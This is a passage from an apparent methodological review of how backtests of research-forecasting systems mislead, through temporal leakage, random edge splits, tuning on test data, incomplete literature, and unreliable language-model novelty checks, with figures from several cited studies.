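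Gu and Krenn drew their list of concepts from 2.4 million preprints posted by February 2023. They wanted to include the most recent concepts, which is sensible for their forecast from January 2023, but they used the same list in backtests from 2016 and 2019. A two-word concept had to appear in at least nine of the preprints and a longer one in at least six, so a two-word concept that was unknown in 2016 is on the list only if at least nine preprints used it in the next seven years. The graph does contain such concepts. Gu and Krenn show the concepts and pairs whose citations rose fastest from zero in the previous decade, and the topics they mention include perovskite devices and the topology of non-Hermitian systems.

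A network trained on the 2016 graph could therefore learn that a concept with no history is promising. This would not help it forecast from 2023, because by then every concept on the list had already appeared in at least six preprints. Any part of the backtest score that came from this pattern would not carry over. Gu and Krenn did keep the outcomes in chronological order, since the citations they used for training end in 2019, when the test begins.

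No one has measured the size of the effect in either dataset. The AUC of 0.67 in the invented example depends entirely on the rates assumed there, and the real figure could be much smaller, especially at the later cutoffs, where fewer concepts are still unused. Measuring the effect would take one more run of each backtest, with the list rebuilt at the cutoff.

### Splitting the edges at random

A common way to test link prediction is to hide some edges at random and have the program find them. This is reasonable if the aim is to complete a network, for example by finding protein interactions that nobody has recorded. It fails as a test of forecasting because the program is given links from years after the ones it has to predict.

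Concept graphs have an additional problem, because their edges come in bundles. An abstract with five concepts creates ten edges at once. Suppose a tester hides 20% of all edges at random, and one of these ten is among them. Each of the other three concepts in the abstract still has edges to both ends of the hidden pair with a probability of $0.8^2$, or 64%. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.64)^3 = 0.95.$$

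The pair will therefore almost always have a common neighbour that comes from the same abstract that linked them. A program that counts common neighbours could do well by reassembling abstracts, even if it could not forecast. With a time-ordered split, all ten edges from an abstract fall on the same side.

Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Data Splitting Strategies on Parameterized Link Prediction Algorithms*, point to a similar problem in ecology, where earlier research found that random splits separate observations that depend on each other and so make the prediction error look too small. If the papers have dates, a simple remedy is to split them by date. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, does this with its PreScience dataset of about 100,000 AI papers. Programs can use papers from October 2023 to October 2024, and the test covers the following year.

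### Answers left in the graph

Even with the right split, the links to be predicted can remain in the graph that the program reads. This happens most easily with graph neural networks, which describe each node by pooling information from its neighbours. If the link between B and C is still in the graph when the program predicts it, the description of B already includes information from C.

*Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by running the same trained models with and without the test links in the graph. One of its datasets is a co-authorship network split by date. The score is the share of true links that rank above the 50th-highest-ranked false link.

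| Program | Test links removed | Test links left in |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 57.6% | 83.8% |
| MB-GCN | 50.5% | 75.4% |
| GATv2 | 54.9% | 84.2% |
| SEAL | 55.2% | 99.9% |

SEAL goes from finding about half of the links to finding practically all of them. On a network of US airports, where Zhu and colleagues report the AUC, its score rises only from 0.951 to 0.972. The AUC had little room to rise, so a reader who looked only at a high AUC might not notice the mistake.

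Zhu and colleagues explain that developers can leave test links in the input graph by accident when they adapt software for classifying nodes, a task in which edges are only background information and need not be hidden. Developers may also include the test links deliberately, so that the test graph resembles the training graph. Some popular benchmarks are designed to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues consider it a common oversight in work on private data.

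If the links a program is learning to predict stay in the graph during training, it scores lower on a test without leakage. It learns to recognise links already in the graph, but the links it must predict in the test are absent. On a sparse network of shopping queries and products, removing these links during training raised SAGE's score (the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if every true link comes first) from 4 to 66. Nodes with few links, which in a concept graph are the rare concepts, are affected most because one extra link is a large part of the program's information about them.

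Zhu and colleagues' software finds and removes all test links in the graph. For concept graphs, the tester should also remove every other edge that comes only from the papers that created the test links, for the same reason that random splits fail.

### Batches that cut through a year

Some programs read the edges in order of date and update a memory of each node as they go. To save time, they process the edges in batches, often of 200. *From Link Prediction to Forecasting* (Lampert, Blöcker and Scholtes, 2024) shows that this can leak information when many edges have the same date. For example, a dataset of United Nations votes has about 14,400 edges per year, which fill 72 batches. By the time a program forecasts the last batch of a year, it has already stored the other 71, so it uses most of that year's edges to predict the rest.

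Lampert and colleagues evaluated nine programs in two ways, with batches and with windows that keep everything from one date together, and changed nothing else. On the UN votes, the AUC of the three programs with a memory fell by 27% to 28%. On data about the US Congress, the AUC of one of them, TGN, fell by 31%. The AUC of the programs without a memory mostly changed by a few per cent, often upwards. On two other datasets with coarse dates, however, the AUC of the programs with a memory hardly changed.

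A further check supports leakage as the explanation. Lampert and colleagues shuffled the edges within each date, which should make no difference to a forecast without leakage. Scores dropped substantially under the batch method but not with the windows, so the order of the records had been leaking information.

Concept graphs are open to this problem whenever they date papers only by year. The fault can also be in code the tester downloaded. *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026) reports several such faults in released code. TPNet could use some events to predict others that happened at the same time. In DyGFormer, the padding used to make sequences equal in length was correlated with the right answers. DyGFormer did best at forecasting links between scientific subfields, and those scores are in doubt only if the testers ran the released code without correcting it.

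### Training on answers that didn't exist yet

A program that learns to forecast needs examples from the past, each consisting of a graph and the links that followed. If an example starts from the graph at time $s$ and the horizon is $\Delta$, its answers are complete only at $s+\Delta$. A tester with a cutoff at $t$ may therefore use it only if

$$s + \Delta \le t.$$

With a three-year horizon and a cutoff at the end of 2019, the most recent usable graph is from the end of 2016. The 2018 graph resembles the test more closely, but its answers include the links of 2020 and 2021, which are also answers in the test. Krenn and Zeilinger kept to this limit, as did Gu and Krenn.

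The rule is easy to break when the dates in a dataset don't mean what the documentation claims. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits four datasets from a widely used benchmark. In one, a program forecasts how each user's listening will be divided among music genres. After each forecast, the program receives the right answer to learn from before it makes the next one.

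The documentation of this dataset and two others describes each answer as a summary of the following week. Wang, Qu and colleagues compared the answers with the raw records for each day from eight days before the stated date to eight days after. They found that each answer summarises a single day, about five days after its date. For example, a program that forecasts Saturday on a simulated Monday gets the answer immediately. It then forecasts Sunday already knowing how the user will spend Saturday.

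The correction for the leak was to withhold each answer until the day it described was over. Programs that used past answers then lost between 3% and 17% of their scores, while the scores of those that used only the raw records hardly changed. Before the correction, past answers had looked like the more useful input. Afterwards, the raw records were better for music, and the two were nearly equal on the other two datasets. The leak had therefore also misled developers about which method to build on.

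The fourth dataset covers annual trade in farm products between countries. In the test, programs could read all of a year's trade before forecasting it, so a program that only counted and learned nothing scored perfectly.

Wang, Qu and colleagues recommend recording two dates for every answer: when the forecast is due and the date by which the outcome is complete. In research forecasting, this matters most for citations, which keep arriving for years. If a tester uses citation counts downloaded in 2023 to describe papers at a 2016 cutoff, the counts show which papers later became influential. Gu and Krenn stored yearly citations from 2012 as well as the totals, so a tester can reconstruct the counts at an earlier date.

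### Choosing the settings on the test

Every forecasting program has settings, such as how many past years to consider or how long to train. If the tester tries many settings and reports only the best test score, that score is too high even if no run had access to the future. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each would on average put 30 future links in its top 100. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will have about 39 by luck alone.

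Jiao and colleagues measured this effect for 11 methods on 60 networks. They chose each method's settings once by the AUC on the test links and once by the AUC on a separate validation set, then compared the two choices on the same test links. Choosing on the test links overstated the AUC by 3.6% on average. The overstatement was 0.5% for a simple method based on short paths and 7.7% for the most affected method, which passes similarity along several steps. On one type of network, that method's AUC was overstated by 15.6%.

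The AUC of the popularity network on Science4Cast was only about 2% lower than the best result, so an overstatement of 3.6% could easily change the order of the competitors. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, the order did change. DeepWalk, a method based on random walks, came first when they chose settings on the test data, but a graph neural network came first when they didn't. With larger test sets, DeepWalk appeared to be among the best two or three methods when it was actually among the three worst.

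These networks are small, with at most about 6,500 nodes, and the splits are random, so the percentages may not apply to concept graphs. Jiao and colleagues also suggest that the neural networks did worse with a validation set partly because holding out those links left fewer for training, and this part of the gap isn't leakage.

The practice used to be normal. In the paper's acknowledgements, co-author Tao Zhou recalls arguing with Junming Huang more than a decade earlier about whether it was acceptable. Zhou thought it was, and Huang withdrew as a co-author of their 2014 article. Zhou now writes that the results "strongly demonstrate" that Huang was right.

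### Choosing settings without future outcomes

A validation set from before the cutoff is the standard remedy, but it is less convenient for programs whose best settings change as the literature grows. Wu and colleagues studied this problem in the Sourati and Evans program that includes scientists in the graph. The program takes random walks through the literature, stepping from one material, author or property to another in the same paper. It then places items that appear in similar walks close together and ranks materials by how close they are to "thermoelectricity".

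The results depend heavily on the number of walks. Too few walks cover only part of the relevant literature, and too many dilute it. In one version, as the number of walks grew, the share of the top 50 materials that later papers connected with thermoelectricity peaked at 64% and then fell below 20%. Finding that peak requires the later papers, so a tester who reports it has used information from the future.

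Wu and colleagues' alternative, Query–Anchor Agreement, needs only information from before the cutoff. It ranks the same candidates twice. The first ranking is the forecast itself, by closeness to "thermoelectricity". For the second, it takes the materials already known to be thermoelectric, which they call anchors, and ranks each candidate by its average similarity to the ten nearest anchors. If $Q_L$ and $A_L$ are the top $L$ candidates in the two rankings, the agreement at depth $L$ is

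$$\frac{|Q_L \cap A_L|}{L}.$$

Wu and colleagues average the agreement between the two rankings over four depths, from 500 to 4,000 of the 12,619 candidate materials, and over ten runs. They repeat the calculation with increasing numbers of walks, smooth the curve, and choose the smallest number of walks that reaches 99% of the highest agreement. They expect more walks to add little that is relevant once the two rankings stop converging.

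They tested this with three kinds of walk on thermoelectric materials and on drugs that entered COVID-19 trials between January 2020 and July 2021. Uniform walks can step to any item in a paper, balanced walks visit materials or drugs about as often as authors and properties together, and direct walks mostly skip the authors. The table gives the share of top candidates that were hits, first with the number of walks that proved best in hindsight and then with the number chosen by agreement.

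| Forecast and kind of walk | Top 50, hindsight | Top 50, agreement | Top 250, hindsight | Top 250, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectrics, uniform | 83.0% | 79.0% | 51.1% | 50.5% |
| Thermoelectrics, balanced | 79.2% | 77.0% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| Thermoelectrics, direct | 64.2% | 58.0% | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| COVID-19 drugs, uniform | 52.0% | 37.4% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| COVID-19 drugs, balanced | 48.0% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 32.9% |
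| COVID-19 drugs, direct | 44.2% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 28.4% |

For the top 250, the average gap between choosing by agreement and choosing by hindsight is 1.86 percentage points. For the top 50, which matter more to someone with a limited budget, the average gap is about 8 points and the largest is 14.6. The table also shows how much hindsight can inflate the reported precision of a research forecast. With uniform walks, a tester who chose the number of walks by its results would report a precision of 52% for the COVID-19 drugs, while someone choosing by agreement in January 2020 would have got 37%. A better rule for choosing might narrow the gap.

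Wu and colleagues found that a simpler rule fails: choosing the number of walks that best recovers the thermoelectrics already known at the cutoff. Recovery kept improving until it was almost perfect, at more than a million walks, while the forecasts were best with 400,000 or fewer. The program learns from literature that includes the known materials, so this rule rewards it for memorising them.

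Another option is to choose the number of walks in an earlier backtest and then retrain the program on everything up to the real cutoff. Wu and colleagues object that holding out recent papers makes the forecast less current. Retraining would avoid that, though the best number of walks may have changed by then. Their own rule also needs a test on fresh data because the outcomes of both benchmarks were already public when they designed the method, even though they fixed the number of anchors before running any experiments. High agreement shows only that two views of the same literature coincide, so the forecast could still be wrong.

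### Later text under an earlier date

A database may combine the date of a preprint's first version with the abstract of its latest. For example, the first version of Lampert and colleagues' article dates from June 2024 and the third from February 2026. If the last revision added a concept to the abstract, a graph built from the first date and the latest text would contain the new edges 20 months too early. With a cutoff at the end of 2024, the forecaster's input would include connections that nobody had yet published.

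Using only the journal's date causes the opposite error, because a link that anyone could have read about in June 2024 would count as a successful forecast in 2026. To avoid both errors, the tester needs to keep each version of an abstract with its own date.

Information from the future can also enter through the language model that represents the meaning of concepts, if that model was trained on papers published after the cutoff. In the materials backtest of Marwitz and colleagues, which had a cutoff at the end of 2019, meaning predicted links between distant pairs of concepts better than popularity did. The representations of meaning came from MatSciBERT, which appeared in 2021. If its training data included papers from 2020 or 2021, it may have represented two concepts as similar partly because those papers discussed them together. This could have affected the result, but a few later papers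 among a great many might make no visible difference, and the size of any effect is unmeasured.

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by training their representation from scratch on papers published before the cutoff. That is harder with a large language model, but an easier check is to score only the links that formed after the model's training data ends and see whether its advantage over popularity remains.

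## How missing literature makes old links look new

A backtest can mislead even without leaked future information, because its record of the past is incomplete. Calling a pair of concepts "unlinked" only means that no paper in the database connects them under the names the tester searched for.

### Why links go missing

Gu and Krenn say their program forecasts which pairs of concepts that have "never been jointly investigated before in any scientific paper" will become highly cited. Their graph supports a narrower claim, because its edges come only from papers whose titles or abstracts contain two concepts from their list. These make up 21 million of the about 93 million papers in OpenAlex, a free index. Most of the others are presumably about unrelated fields, but some will be optics papers that combine two concepts in the body and name only one in the abstract.

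Some databases deliberately cover only part of the literature. Sui and colleagues built their graph of power engineering from papers published since 2000 in 33 of OpenAlex's topics. A pair that someone linked in 1995, or in a journal that OpenAlex files under another topic, can look new in this graph.

Names are a bigger problem, even in astronomy, which has an unusually good tool for handling them. A star can have a common name and several catalogue numbers, and the SIMBAD database collects these aliases. In *Predicting New Concept–Object Associations in Astronomy by Mining the Literature*, Li, Accomazzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract object names from the full text of papers and looked each one up in SIMBAD. Only 43% of the 376,692 names had a match, and these referred to 100,560 objects. Li and colleagues discarded the unmatched names, which left 66% of the original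 mentions. Any association that depended on the discarded mentions is missing from their graph.

General research concepts have no such catalogue, so they accumulate variant names. If one concept has three names on the list and another has four, they make 12 pairs of names. If a paper links only one of these pairs, the other 11 can still look unlinked. Those 11 are strong candidates for a forecaster to predict, because scientists already study the two concepts together.

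Concepts can also overlap without being synonyms. The 9,999 concepts in the astronomy graph were made by automatically grouping similar phrases, and Li and colleagues found that this splits associations that belong together. To compensate, they blended each concept's predictions with those of the 100 concepts closest in meaning. This improves the ranking but doesn't change the definition of a new link. An object that papers have already linked to one concept still counts as a discovery when it is later linked to another with nearly the same meaning, and the blending may rank such objects higher.

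Databases often hold several records of one work, and a link looks newer than it is if the earliest record is missing or dated too late.

### How much this inflates a score

Suppose 40 of a forecaster's 100 highest-ranked pairs were already linked in earlier papers that the database doesn't contain. Scientists are already working on these pairs, so 90% of them appear as links in the database within the forecast horizon, producing 36 hits. Of the 60 pairs that are truly new, 30% become linked, adding 18 hits. The tester counts 54 hits and reports a precision of 54%, but the precision on truly new pairs is 30%, and two-thirds of the hits are rediscoveries.

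In general, let $m$ be the share of the top pairs that someone had already joined, $r$ the share of those that resurface, and $p$ the share of truly new pairs that become linked. Then

$$\text{measured precision} = m\,r + (1-m)\,p.$$

The table keeps $r$ at 90% and $p$ at 30% and changes only the number of old links among the top 100.

| Old links in the top 100 | Measured precision | Share of hits that are rediscoveries |
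|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 36% | 25% |
| 20 | 42% | 43% |
| 40 | 54% | 67% |
| 60 | 66% | 82% |

The forecaster is equally good at predicting new links in every row, yet its score more than doubles as the database gets worse. Precision figures from two databases are therefore hard to compare unless both testers have checked for old links counted as new.

Hidden old links may be rare among all candidates but still common at the top of the ranking. Like visible links, they usually join concepts with many shared neighbours, and a forecaster learns to rank such pairs highly. When it ranks a hidden old link highly, it is recovering a past link rather than predicting a new one.

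The tester can also make the opposite error and score a correct forecast as a miss, because it came true in a journal the database doesn't cover or under a name the tester doesn't recognise. If the database picks up only two-thirds of the 18 truly new links in the example, 12 of them count as hits and the measured precision falls to 48%. This is closer to the true 30%, but three-quarters of the hits are now rediscoveries.

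The two errors don't cancel when a tester compares programs. At these rates, a program that suggested only old links would score 90%, and one that suggested only new ones would score 20%.

### The power-engineering study

Sui and colleagues measured part of this effect. They removed duplicates from 1.2 million abstracts, leaving 1.14 million papers. They used a language model to extract the concepts from each abstract and label each one as a problem, method, object, setting or metric. They then used a neural network to process eight snapshots of the resulting graph, taken six months apart, and rank pairs that joined one of the 1,500 most active methods to one of the 1,500 most active problems or objects.

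Sui and colleagues ran the system at five cutoffs, two years apart, from December 2013 to December 2021. At each cutoff, the network learned only from outcomes already complete. Before each evaluation, they recorded the question, data, main measure and success criterion in a time-stamped log. Their claims about the whole system, which also forecasts the growth of topics and simulates interventions, are based on 42 pre-registered tests. Of these, 28 met their criterion, 4 met it in part, 6 failed and 4 had no criterion. Reporting the failures makes it less likely that the successes were selectively reported.

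For links between methods and their targets, two sets of candidates were scored at the 2015 and 2019 cutoffs, with a 24-month horizon. One set contained all pairs without a recorded link. The other kept a pair only if no earlier paper had mentioned its concepts together under any variant of their names. It also excluded a pair if an earlier paper had linked longer names containing the two concepts. For example, a paper on a "hybrid deep learning model" for "short-term load forecasting" would rule out the pair "deep learning" and "load forecasting".

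| | 2015, all pairs | 2015, new pairs | 2019, all pairs | 2019, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 100 | 49% | 36% | 72% | 50% |
| Base rate | 1.40% | 0.81% | 1.75% | 1.02% |
| Enrichment | 35 | 44 | 41 | 49 |
| Precision at 100, shared neighbours only | 30% | 18% | 23% | 15% |

The strict rule cut the network's precision by more than a quarter in both years. Enrichment did not fall, because the base rate fell further, by 42%. The excluded pairs must therefore have been much more likely than the others to become linked. If the rule removed one candidate in ten in 2019, for example, about 8% of the removed pairs became linked, compared with 1% of the pairs it kept.

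The ordinary test counts old links as correct predictions for every method, including one that picks pairs at random. When the strict rule excluded these links, the network still found new links far more often than chance. Its precision in 2019 was 3.3 times that of the shared-neighbour score, compared with 3.1 times on all pairs. In 2015 the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2. The apparent rise in enrichment means little, because the 95% interval for the precision of 50% runs from 41% to 59%, which corresponds to an enrichment between 40 and 58.

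The difference between 72% and 50% isn't the share of rediscoveries, because Sui and colleagues ranked the new pairs afresh. The 100 highest-ranked new pairs therefore include some from further down the original list, where precision would be lower anyway. The pairs are also new only relative to a collection that starts in 2000. Sui and colleagues say they had seen the December 2019 cutoff during development, at least for forecasts of topic growth, so the 2015 figures may be more reliable.

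A broader test used the strict treatment of names at all five cutoffs, for all 15 combinations of the five kinds of concept. The network's average precision was higher than that of the strongest of 11 baselines in all 75 cases, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 74. The signal seems to be real, but for links other than those between a method and its target, the network had only a small lead over a much simpler program, a standard decision-tree model given the same measurements of each pair.

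Duplicates were a bigger problem when Sui and colleagues estimated how a sudden wave of interest affects a topic. For this they looked for bursts, in which at least two works on a new pair appear within three months. Duplicates made up only 4.5% of the records but 83% of the bursts that a naive search detected, because real bursts are rare, while any new pair in a paper with two records looks like a burst. Suppose 45 of every 1,000 new pairs come from a paper that the database lists twice within three months, and another 9 attract a second, independent paper in that time. Duplicates then account for 45 of the 54 apparent bursts, or 83%.

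The figures for current forecasts are the most striking. Sui and colleagues ranked unlinked pairs as of December 2025 and checked how many of the top 200 were new:

- 83% had never appeared together under their exact names;
- 33% had never appeared together under any spelling variant or synonym;
- 25% also passed the rule about longer names.

A search for exact names would therefore classify 166 of the 200 pairs as new, but only 50 meet the strictest rule. If the other 150 resurfaced and the 50 new pairs formed at the rates assumed in the invented example, a tester who scored all 200 would report 75% precision, but nine-tenths of the hits would be rediscoveries.

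Sui and colleagues searched beyond their own collection for earlier links between the pairs they name in the article, such as isolation forests (a method for spotting anomalies) and transient stability assessment. They searched two scholarly databases and the web, then used a language model to judge whether any result had already made the connection. This extra step is sensible, but its value depends on how well language models judge novelty.

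### Novelty checks that make new work sound old

Language models can recognise an open question and still describe it as partly answered. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on 40 questions from papers that the Conference on Language Modeling had just accepted. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the right answer was that nobody had studied the question.

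When Zyskind asked for a yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly labeled 98% of the questions as unstudied. When Zyskind asked as a researcher would before starting a project, it plainly described only 8% as unstudied. The most common error was to call the question open but describe related work as having answered most of it. The gap between the two kinds of answer was 30 to 62 percentage points for the other five systems. Across 22 models, the more capable ones gave more accurate yes-or-no answers but had larger gaps.

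The hedging comes largely from the closest earlier paper. On another set of open questions, replacing that paper with one that shared only the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%. The models' answers also overstated what such papers had done. On the conference questions, 34 of their 43 claims that a paper nearly answered the question were wrong, though the models rejected 31 of those 34 when checking the papers separately. A fixed template that opened with the model's own yes-or-no judgment raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

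AI models labelled the answers in this study and also played the part of readers deciding whether to pursue a project. They hardly ever advised dropping it, but they advised explaining what was new in response to 84% of the unclear answers and 23% of the clear ones. Whether human researchers would react the same way is untested.

Automated checks similarly overstate how many open problems have been solved. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) describes a system that searched for papers that had solved catalogued problems in database research and AI. The system compared a paper with a problem 3,856 times and reported seven solutions, but only one resolved the central question in the problem's statement.

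Tests on older papers can introduce another error. When Zyskind gave the six systems ideas from 2022 and 2023 conference submissions, the systems labelled 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel as already studied, compared with 28% of those rated least novel. The systems also recognised more of the highly rated submissions, so they may have counted the submission itself as earlier work on the same idea.

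### Novelty checks that miss old work

Zyskind's experiments also show the reverse error, in which a model calls a studied question new. One experiment used 40 questions that published papers had already answered. When given the answering paper, Astra and Claude Sonnet recognised 98–100% of the questions as studied. Zyskind then replaced that paper with another on the same topic. Astra could name the missing paper from memory for 26 questions and judged 92% of these to be studied, compared with 21% of the other 14. Sonnet could name it for 28 and judged 68% of these to be studied, compared with 25% of the other 12. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a model that neither finds nor remembers the answering paper will usually call the question new.

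This matters most when a language model also wrote the idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other 14 were showcase examples published by the developers of two idea generators. For 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method copied earlier work or borrowed a significant part of it without credit, and the original authors agreed. The figure was 36% when Gupta and Pruthi included cases in which they could not reach the original authors.

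One of the showcase proposals matched a 2023 paper step by step, but called that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study had missed the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for copying. A search for the paper's exact terms would miss it too.

Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to find it, although the original authors' corrections limit this bias. They also didn't run the same search on human proposals, so it's unclear how much worse the AI-written ones are. The models date from 2024.

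Their test of automatic detectors suggests that such checks fail more often at finding the source than at recognising a copy. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Given a copy and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised about 89% of the copies. When the models had to find the source through a scholarly search engine, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that the search found the source for 58% of the copies with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies submitted to it.

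Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is original. If 24% of proposals are copies and the check catches 51–69% of them without rejecting any original work, then 9–13% of the proposals that pass are copies.

Stricter checks have a drawback, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* for systems that generate research ideas automatically. They disguised each of 95 recent conference papers in four ways, making 380 copies. A good check should reject a copy when its source is among the supplied papers and pass it when the source has been removed. It should also pass the study's 400 generated ideas, which were absent from the supplied papers but which researchers later published at least in part.

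| Novelty check | Copies rejected, source supplied | Copies rejected, source removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 338 of 380 | 260 of 380 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 of 380 | 117 of 380 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |
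| AutoResearchClaw | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0.0% |

ResearchAgent's rating looks fairly good in the first column, but it rejects most of the copies even without the source, and it also rejects nearly all the ideas that researchers went on to publish. AutoResearchClaw compares only wording, so it never rejects a good idea but misses more than three-quarters of the copies.

Liu and colleagues' own check, ClaimNov, breaks a proposal into separate claims, looks for earlier work on each, and gives a language model the results to judge as a whole. A version that rejected a proposal whenever earlier work covered one central claim caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. Much good research builds on established parts, so one old claim is a poor reason to call the whole proposal old.

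Most of these checks recognise copies much better than Gupta and Pruthi's results would suggest, but Liu and colleagues made the search easy. For the copies, they gave each check at most 20 papers to consider, including the source. In practice, a check has to find the source among millions of papers, the step at which the older systems failed.

### Solved problems listed as open

Missing literature is easier to see in mathematics, because a published proof either settles a problem or doesn't. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) explains that "open" in this database roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

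GPT-5 searched for a solution to every open Erdős problem and found published solutions to ten. People had missed them for reasons that resemble the gaps in a concept graph. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems. The published review of that paper omits the remark, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier article in German.

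A model can also reproduce a published proof without naming its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about the smallest number of constraints that a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. After several wrong arguments, it gave a correct proof of a lower bound, and they found a matching construction themselves. They believed they had settled a question that had interested them for years, until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, with a proof of the lower bound identical to GPT-5's. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, it named Alon's paper.

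Similar cases followed as the models improved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026, and that one of them, problem 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A database of journal articles would not have contained the test question.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how common this is. In one project, an AI system and human experts screened 700 problems that Bloom's database listed as open and resolved the status of 13. Five had seemingly new solutions and eight already had solutions in the literature, so 62% of the apparent successes were rediscoveries.

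A wider tally from July 2026 is more favourable. It lists about 60 AI results on Erdős problems, obtained without significant human involvement, for which nobody has identified comparable earlier work. For about 25 others, someone identified such work only afterwards. So about 30% of the results that could at first have passed as new had a precedent, and that share can rise if people find more old papers.

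AI systems can also do more than rediscover known results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 open problems, cites the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI system disproved in May 2026. Bloom writes there that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and were solved with small changes to known techniques, but makes an exception for this conjecture and two other problems, and calls their solution a watershed.

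Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems and the budget in advance, so failures count as well as successes. They acknowledge that this can't show how much of a solution was already in the literature. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a range, from a model reproducing a published proof to one combining known results in a way that counts as legitimate research, and it can be hard to tell where a given solution falls.

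Bloom, Tao and others have started to record on the problem website when GPT-5 and other models have searched for a published solution and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate". It can't prove that no published solution exists, but it gives the next person more information than the label "open".

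## Backtests of language models as research forecasters

A program that ranks pairs in a concept graph uses only the information the tester puts in the graph, but a language model also draws on its training data, which cover a large part of the internet. If those data include papers from after the cutoff, the model has been trained on some of the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. A tester can't undo this training exposure by deleting later papers from the input.

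In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can get the answer from its training, a search engine or the choice of questions. Their examples come from news forecasting, but research benchmarks can have the same problems.

### How the answer gets in

Testers usually trust the training cutoff that the developer states and test only on later events. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it said there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Still, developers state cutoffs to tell users after what date answers become unreliable, and the date may cover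 only the main stage of training, not later stages with newer data.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, using a filter that is supposed to exclude pages published after the cutoff. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page predates the cutoff, a search engine may rank pages by what people later found important.

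El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters let later information through. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each, with the cutoff in Google's filter set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One page about North Korean missiles dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article contained later information only in a list of related stories, one of which reported the launch in question.

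OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened after its training cutoff. The measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Strong hints or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
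| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

A forecaster who always put 51% on the right answer would score 0.240, and one who always put 67% on it would score 0.109. So the leak-free pages were almost useless, and a few leaky ones made the model look like a good forecaster. The experiment probably overstates the effect of leakage in ordinary searches, since it used only questions whose answers had turned up in a Google search and gave the model the leaky pages without the others.

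The choice of questions can leak the answer even to a model with no search engine. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester in 2025 who uses only settled questions can include this one only if she has died, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were trivial for this kind of reason.

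Questions written after the event can also be suspiciously detailed. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this without having read the news story. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset that contains this one.

Research benchmarks are prone to leakage because their developers usually write the questions from published papers. The text around a question can also give the answer away, as Gangloff (2026) found in *What makes a theorem interesting?*. Gangloff trained a program to rank theorems that mathematicians had singled out above dull variants written by a language model. The program ranked the real theorem first in 62% of cases, against 26% for random choice. But some of its inputs measured how well each statement followed from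 the preceding text, which authors write to lead up to the real theorem. Without those inputs, the program succeeded in 33% of cases, against 21% for random choice.

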